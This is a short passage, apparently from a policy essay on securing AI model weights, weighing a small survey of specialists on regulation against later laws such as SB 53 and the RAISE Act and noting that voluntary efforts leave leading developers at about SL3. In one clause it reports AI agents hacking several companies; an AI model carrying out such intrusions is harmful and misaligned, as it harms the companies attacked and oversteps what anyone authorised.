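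That forecast looks right so far about both Congress and the states. But the survey was small, and it predated the enactment of SB 53 and the RAISE Act and AI agents' hacks of several companies. The specialists were also judging measures against catastrophic harm from AI in general, not theft. Their preference for voluntary standards is harder to apply to weight security, where voluntary efforts have left the leading developers at roughly SL3.
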